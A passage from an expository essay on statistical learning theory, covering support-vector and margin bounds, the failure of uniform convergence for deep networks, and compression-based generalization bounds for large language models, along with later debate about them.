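To prove the bound, suppose we train the machine on all but one example, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every example. Leaving out an example that is not a support vector does not change the surface, so the machine still classifies that example correctly. Errors can therefore occur only on support vectors, and the fraction of errors is at most the number of support vectors divided by the number of examples. Averaged over all possible training sets, the fraction of errors equals the expected true error of a machine trained on one example fewer. The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) reports that Chervonenkis dated the result to 1966, before the theorem on uniform convergence was published.

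On the NIST data, the machine for the digit 9 had 2,765 support vectors among 60,000 examples, so the bound is 4.6%. It made 63 errors on the 10,000 test digits, or 0.63%. The bound is seven times that rate, but it is still informative, because a machine that always answered "not a nine" would be wrong about 10% of the time. The combined system of ten machines can make an error only if at least one of them does, so its bound is the sum of theirs. That bound is much weaker, at 30% compared with an observed error rate of 1.1%.

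Even the 4.6% is not strictly a guarantee. Vapnik had proved the bound for data that a surface can separate without errors, and the machine for the digit 9 made one training error. Burges's version of the proof covers this case by counting training errors as support vectors. But the bound also concerns averages over many training sets, and Cortes and Vapnik had only one. They used the observed number of support vectors instead of the expected number, and found it remarkable that the bound still held in all their experiments.

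Burges called this bound elegant but had "yet to find a use" for it, because the error often goes up when the number of support vectors goes down. In the postal results, for example, the degree-2 machines had the fewest support vectors, 127, but a higher error rate than the degree-6 machines, which had 185.

The argument about weights leads back to SRM. Suppose all the data lie within a distance R of the origin, and consider only surfaces that separate them with a margin of at least Δ. In a 2005 article, Vapnik gives the bound

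h ≤ min(R²/Δ², n) + 1.

If R is 1 and Δ is 0.1, h is at most 101, whether the space has a thousand dimensions or infinitely many. For 7,300 examples, Vapnik's 1991 formula would add 29 percentage points to the training error. This is still a lot, but the bound is no longer vacuous. Limiting the length of w means requiring a wide margin, so an SVM appears to follow SRM by picking, among the surfaces that fit the data, one from the class with the lowest capacity. In the 2005 article, Vapnik still described SVMs as a realization of SRM.

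### A margin known only after the fact

This argument has a gap. SRM requires the classes to be arranged before anyone looks at the data, but a surface's margin can only be measured once the training points are known. The classes therefore depend on the sample, and the VC bound does not cover that case. Burges wrote in 1998 that the original argument was "known to be flawed" for this reason, and referred readers to Vapnik's 1995 book. He also wrote that no theory at the time guaranteed that a given family of SVMs would be accurate on a given problem. Burges had learned the subject from Vapnik and made these criticisms while recommending the method.

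Burges did find a similar machine for which SRM works rigorously. It assigns no label to points that fall inside the margin or outside a fixed ball, and those points never count as errors. But a real digit reader has to label every image, so this result does not establish whether SRM works rigorously for SVMs.

He also tested whether the questionable formula was useful in practice. He trained on 10,000 NIST digits, tested on 60,000, and varied the width σ of the exponential kernel. In the case he plotted, the VC bound was about a hundred times the test error, but both were lowest at the same width. For the digits 2 to 9, the σ² that minimized the bound was within a factor of two of the value that minimized the test error. The support-vector bound was tighter but had no minimum in the range he tried, so it could not be used to choose a width. Evidently a bound can be far too high and still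 rank machines in roughly the right order, which is all that SRM requires.

Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998) were already giving a rigorous answer to the problem of the margin. In *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, they extended SRM to classes chosen in response to the data. Their basic idea is similar to how ordinary SRM divides the permitted probability of failure, η, among many classes. One can prove a valid bound for any single margin fixed in advance. Listing the possible margins beforehand (1, ½, ¼ and so on) and giving each a share of η produces a bound that holds for all of them together, and therefore for the margin that the data turn out to allow.

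Burges noted, however, that the new bounds were much looser than the VC bounds, which were already very loose. Later work tightened the bounds. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002) has constants of 9 or 18, whereas earlier bounds had 1,000 or left the constant unstated. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) eliminated the extra logarithmic factors of the 1998 result. It used Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 proof that at most R²/Δ² of the support vectors are essential, meaning that removing one of them changes the surface. A wide margin therefore also limits the number of essential support vectors, which connects Cortes and Vapnik's two arguments.

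For data that a surface through the origin separates without errors, Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*, proved that with probability at least 1 − η,

true error ≤ (c/ℓ)·(R²/Δ² + ln(1/η)).

Here ℓ is the number of training examples, R and Δ are the values measured on those examples, and c is a constant that is the same for every problem. The theorem applies to a single training set, with a margin known only after training, and its formula does not include the number of dimensions. Because the theorem does not give a value for c, we cannot use it to calculate an error rate for the 1995 digit readers.

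## Do the guarantees hold for today's neural networks?

In 1995, the year of Jackel and Vapnik's bets, the statistician Leo Breiman asked why neural networks with a great many parameters do not overfit their training data, and what their effective number of parameters is. One possible answer from VC theory was that training reaches only a small part of what a network could compute in principle, so its effective capacity is much lower than its parameter count suggests. An experiment in 2016 made that answer very hard to defend.

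The VC theorems are still true, but they guarantee nothing useful for networks of today's size. Newer bounds, which depend on how far one can compress a trained network, give real guarantees for some language models. These guarantees are loose and don't explain why the networks compress so well.

### Networks that memorize

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images. They trained each design once with the correct labels and once with random labels. Although the random labels had no relation to the images, a small version of Google's Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters, matched every training label in both cases. On new images it was right 86% of the time after training on the correct labels and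 10%, the rate for guessing, after training on random ones. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network memorized 95% of the random labels.

The VC bound holds for every distribution, including one with random labels. The generalization gap with random labels was 90 percentage points, so a valid bound that depends only on the class of functions and the number of examples must be at least that large. The same bound applies to the real labels, where the gap was 14 points. Assuming that training reaches only a small part of the class doesn't justify a smaller bound, because the same training method, with the same settings, found functions that fit the random labels.

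Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual ways of limiting capacity, such as weight decay, which Vapnik had counted as structural risk minimization (SRM) in 1991. Inception's accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images was 89% with weight decay and randomly cropped training images, only 3 points higher than without them. The effect on ImageNet was larger, at 18 points, but the network was still right 60% of the time without any such methods, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

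The design of the network mattered more. A plain network of fully connected layers, with slightly more parameters than Inception, also memorized the whole training set, but it classified only 52% of new images correctly. Inception, a convolutional network, scored over 30 points higher. Since both networks could memorize the training set, the low VC dimension that LeCun's group had cited in 1989 cannot explain the convolutional network's advantage.

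### Perfect fits to noisy data

A calculation by Sterkenburg and colleagues shows why a perfect fit is awkward for the classical theory. Suppose the labels are noisy enough that even the best possible classifier errs on 10% of new examples. A network that fits its training data perfectly then has a training error of zero and a true error of at least 10%. The gap between them is at least 10 percentage points, so no valid bound on it can be lower, however much data there is.

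Sterkenburg and colleagues call such bounds vacuous, which is a little too strong. A proven bound of exactly 10 points would show that the network was as good as any classifier could be. But under uniform convergence the gap would shrink toward zero, which cannot happen here.

The usual picture of capacity also turned out to be incomplete. In SRM, the best class lies somewhere between too simple and too complex. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that this holds only up to the point where a class is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that point, the error on new data falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern *double descent* and found it in both neural networks and methods based on decision trees. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces the pattern to work by physicists in 1989 and to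 a 1991 paper by LeCun and others, written around the time Vapnik became LeCun's colleague at Bell Labs.

### A case against uniform convergence

After 2016, many theorists tried bounds that depend on the trained network itself, for instance on the size of its weights and its margin, much like the margin bounds for support vector machines. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested some of these on five-layer networks trained on the MNIST digits. The error on new digits fell as the training set grew, but the bounds rose, because the weights moved further from their starting values. By their estimates of the rates, ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and made the bounds almost five times larger. (The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches of examples.)

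They then constructed a problem in which uniform convergence fails completely. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which depend only on its label (+1 or −1), and a huge number of noise coordinates, which are random. The classifier is linear. After one step of gradient descent, its weights are the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. They therefore contain the signal, but also a copy of the noise in every training example. With Nagarajan and Kolter's choice of sizes, the classifier's scores come out roughly as follows, where a positive number means a correct answer:

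| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training example | +4 | +32 | +36 |
| A new example | +4 | about 0 | +4 |
| A training example with its noise reversed | +4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier is almost always right on new examples because their noise is unrelated to the noise it memorized. But reversing the noise in every training example makes the classifier get all of them wrong.

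A uniform convergence bound can exclude unlucky samples, as long as their total probability is at most η. But the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. If a quarter of all samples are excluded, both the original and the reversed sample remain at least half the time. The bound must then cover the classifier's performance on the reversed sample, where its error rate is 100% although its true error is close to zero. So the bound must be close to 100 percentage points, even if it covers only the functions that gradient descent actually picks. The same argument applies to bounds that give each function its own value.

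Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres, one slightly larger than the other. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, although its error on random new points was low. Its decision boundary ran between the spheres in most places but bulged around each training point.

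This result is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. The failure occurs because the error on a sample is far above the true error. Vapnik's condition for the consistency of empirical risk minimization concerns only the opposite case, in which training error is below the true error. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their proof would not apply to a one-sided bound, though they know of no easy way to get such a bound from existing methods. They also leave open the possibility that uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay.

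### Bounds from compression

Wilson thinks the puzzle is overstated, and writes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of x. It can fit pure noise perfectly, but when the data follow a simple curve, it finds something close to that curve. VC theory accounts only for the polynomial's ability to fit noise. Wilson argues that one should use a flexible class of functions with a preference for some over others, and that theorems for this case have existed for decades.

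The simplest of them gives each function f a weight P(f) before anyone looks at the data, with weights that add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − η, for all functions at once,

true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/η)) / 2ℓ ].

If all N functions have equal weights, the first term is ln N, as in the 1963 bound. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theorem is essentially structural risk minimization, with the weights as shares of η. PAC-Bayes bounds refine the theorem and cover a range of similar networks instead of a single one.

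To apply the theorem to neural networks, one gives more weight, P(f), to functions that compress to smaller files. For a file of C bits, ln(1/P(f)) is about 0.69·C plus a small correction. With 50,000 training images and η = 0.05, the added term is 24 percentage points for a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes. For the Inception network, stored uncompressed at 32 bits per parameter, it would be about 1,900 points.

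Such a bound can also be tighter for real labels than for random ones. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels in ten categories has to store about 166,000 bits, however well it is compressed. The added term is then at least 107 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. A network may need far fewer bits for real labels. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters.

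That does not contradict Nagarajan and Kolter. In their linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a small classifier that has a good bound and works just as well on new data. They suspect that compression does something similar to neural networks. But a bound on a compressed network does not automatically apply to the original network, and in their example the small classifier's bound cannot be extended to the original classifier.

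### Language models

*Large language models* learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first bounds for them, treating each document as one example. There are too few documents for this to work well, so the models had to be compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the i.i.d. assumption fails, but the authors used a theorem for sequences in which each step may depend on the earlier ones. They took publicly available models, stored their parameters with low precision and obtained these upper limits:

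| Model | Parameters | Error on the next token | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 124 million | 74.8% | 7.61 |
| GPT2 | 355 million | 79.2% | 8.50 |
| GPT2 | 774 million | 89.5% | 10.47 |
| LLaMA2 | 7 billion | 47.5% | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2 | 13 billion | 47.9% | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2 | 70 billion | 58.3% | 6.39 |

Guessing at random among the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA2's vocabulary would give an error of almost 100% and a loss of about 15 bits. A loss of 4.28 bits is equivalent to guessing at random among 19 tokens. This is a meaningful guarantee for models that people used, at a scale where the VC bound is useless.

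Within each family, the guarantee gets worse as the models get larger, although larger models predict better. The LLaMA2 bounds all use the same 1.2 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, the formula above adds roughly 6 points to the bound for the smallest of these models and 20 for the largest, and this increase is greater than the improvement in fit.

In practice, developers train larger models on more data. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues studied this case in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), using Pythia models from 70 million parameters up, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Their bound improves with size because larger models lose less accuracy when their parameters are rounded, and because their loss varies less from token to token. In a typical case, the bound guarantees that the gap between training loss and loss on new text is at most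 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), where a vacuous bound would be near 11. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the guaranteed loss is almost twice the training loss. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because the rounding failed.

Finzi and colleagues chose Pythia because their method needs a model's training data and intermediate versions, and Pythia's are public. Outsiders don't have access to these for the strongest commercial models.

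Not all later bounds have been tighter. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the internal features a model uses rather than its parameters. It bounds GPT-2 Small's loss at 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. For Google's Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing. Both results use 200,000 calibration samples, and with 32,000 the GPT-2 bound is vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends this work to a later stage of training, in which models earn rewards for checkable answers.

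### What an average leaves out

Even if someone proved that a system errs in at most 1% of cases, it could still fail 10,000 times in a million uses. The theorem would not show which cases would fail, and because the usual loss counts every mistake equally, it would not limit how serious the failures are.

The guarantee would also no longer hold if the cases came from a different source. For example, Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier almost never fails on random inputs, but someone who knows the training data can use reversed examples to produce as many failures as they like.

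The guarantees are even narrower for language models. The bound by Lotfi and colleagues covers only how well a model predicts a newly drawn next token in contexts that occur in the data used to compute the bound. They argue that this is still useful to measure because a context usually has many possible continuations, and they found that an estimate of the same quantity closely tracked how well GPT2 models performed on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues concede that predicting natural text may be less relevant than the quality of the text a model generates, which their bound does not cover.

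A more direct use for safety is to bound the error of an automated judge, a model that checks another model's outputs. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) does this for judges adapted from existing safety models. The guarantee applies to the outputs of one fixed model that the judge checks. If a company replaces that model, the distribution of outputs changes and the judge needs a new guarantee.

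### Is there an explanation?

A bound based on compression shows that a particular network generalizes, but it doesn't explain why training finds networks that compress well. Wilson calls it an open question why this tendency seems stronger in larger networks. One of his suggestions is that simple solutions take up more of the space of possible parameter settings, and that this share grows with network size, so training is more likely to find them.

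Sterkenburg and colleagues are skeptical of explanations like this. They argue that deep learning does not contradict the VC theorems because it does not meet their conditions. The class is not simple, and training does not give up fit for simplicity. According to newer accounts, training is instead biased toward simple *individual* functions, such as those with small weights or short descriptions. But a description's length depends on the language used, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects a single function's simplicity to generalization as VC theory does for classes. They accept that compression bounds are valid, but these bounds are tight only if compressible functions fit the data, which is an assumption about the world.

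Their objection seems right about explanation, but it does not weaken the guarantees, since anyone can check whether a given network fits its data and how large its file is.

AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what their developers intend, tend to be harsher about the theory. According to *Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 blog post, all but three or four groups among independent AI safety researchers gave up long ago on a theory of deep learning. Its author then wrote two posts on LessWrong, a forum where many of these researchers discuss their work. The first, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, is about Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and the second is about Nagarajan and Kolter's work. The author used "deep learning theory" to mean the attempt to extend statistical learning theory to neural networks, and admitted that no single paper ever kills a field.

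Within days the author partly changed position, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Conversations and further reading had introduced the author to research on infinitely wide networks, which led to a practical method for choosing training settings on a small network and transferring them to a larger one. But this research addresses other questions, and the author still considers the two papers "genuinely damning" for the older uniform convergence and PAC-Bayes approaches. That judgment is too strong for PAC-Bayes, given the bounds Lotfi and colleagues obtained for LLaMA2.

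Another post, *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, recommends building on *singular learning theory*, which starts from the fact that many parameter settings of a network can compute the same function. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so a learner that weighs all settings by how well they fit will favor simple functions. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh*, one reader suggested that this already explains why large networks generalize. Others, including some who like the theory, replied that it describes an idealized Bayesian learner, not the gradient descent that people use. They also disputed whether its formulas, which become more accurate as data accumulate, are useful for networks with more parameters than examples. One commenter added that the theory shows that networks strongly favor some solutions but doesn't explain why those solutions are good. Sterkenburg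 and colleagues find the same gap in other accounts.

### Vapnik's second theory

Vapnik remained unconvinced by deep learning. In talks during the 2010s he compared it to brute force, and he thought that needing enormous numbers of examples was a sign that one had not understood the problem. In his later work, including his 2020 lectures, he asked how to find a small set of admissible functions that still contains a good one. VC theory explains why the set should be small, but not how to choose it.

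His proposal uses *predicates*, functions ψ(x) that measure some property of an input, such as how symmetric a digit is. Let y be 1 if an image shows an eight and 0 if it does not, and let f(x) be the estimated probability that it does. Vapnik requires that

(1/ℓ) Σ ψ(xᵢ)f(xᵢ) = (1/ℓ) Σ ψ(xᵢ)yᵢ.

If ψ is always 1, the average estimated probability must match the share of eights in the training data. If ψ measures symmetry, the images that f classifies as eights must be, on average, as symmetric as the real ones. Vapnik called these conditions *statistical invariants*. Each one removes functions from the set, but the true probabilities satisfy all of them, apart from sampling error. In principle, the invariants can therefore reduce capacity without removing the best function.

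The mathematics does not determine which predicates to use, and Vapnik considered finding them the part of learning that takes intelligence. He hoped that a few would be enough for many problems. His favorite example was the folklorist Vladimir Propp, who described the plots of Russian folk tales with just 31 elements.
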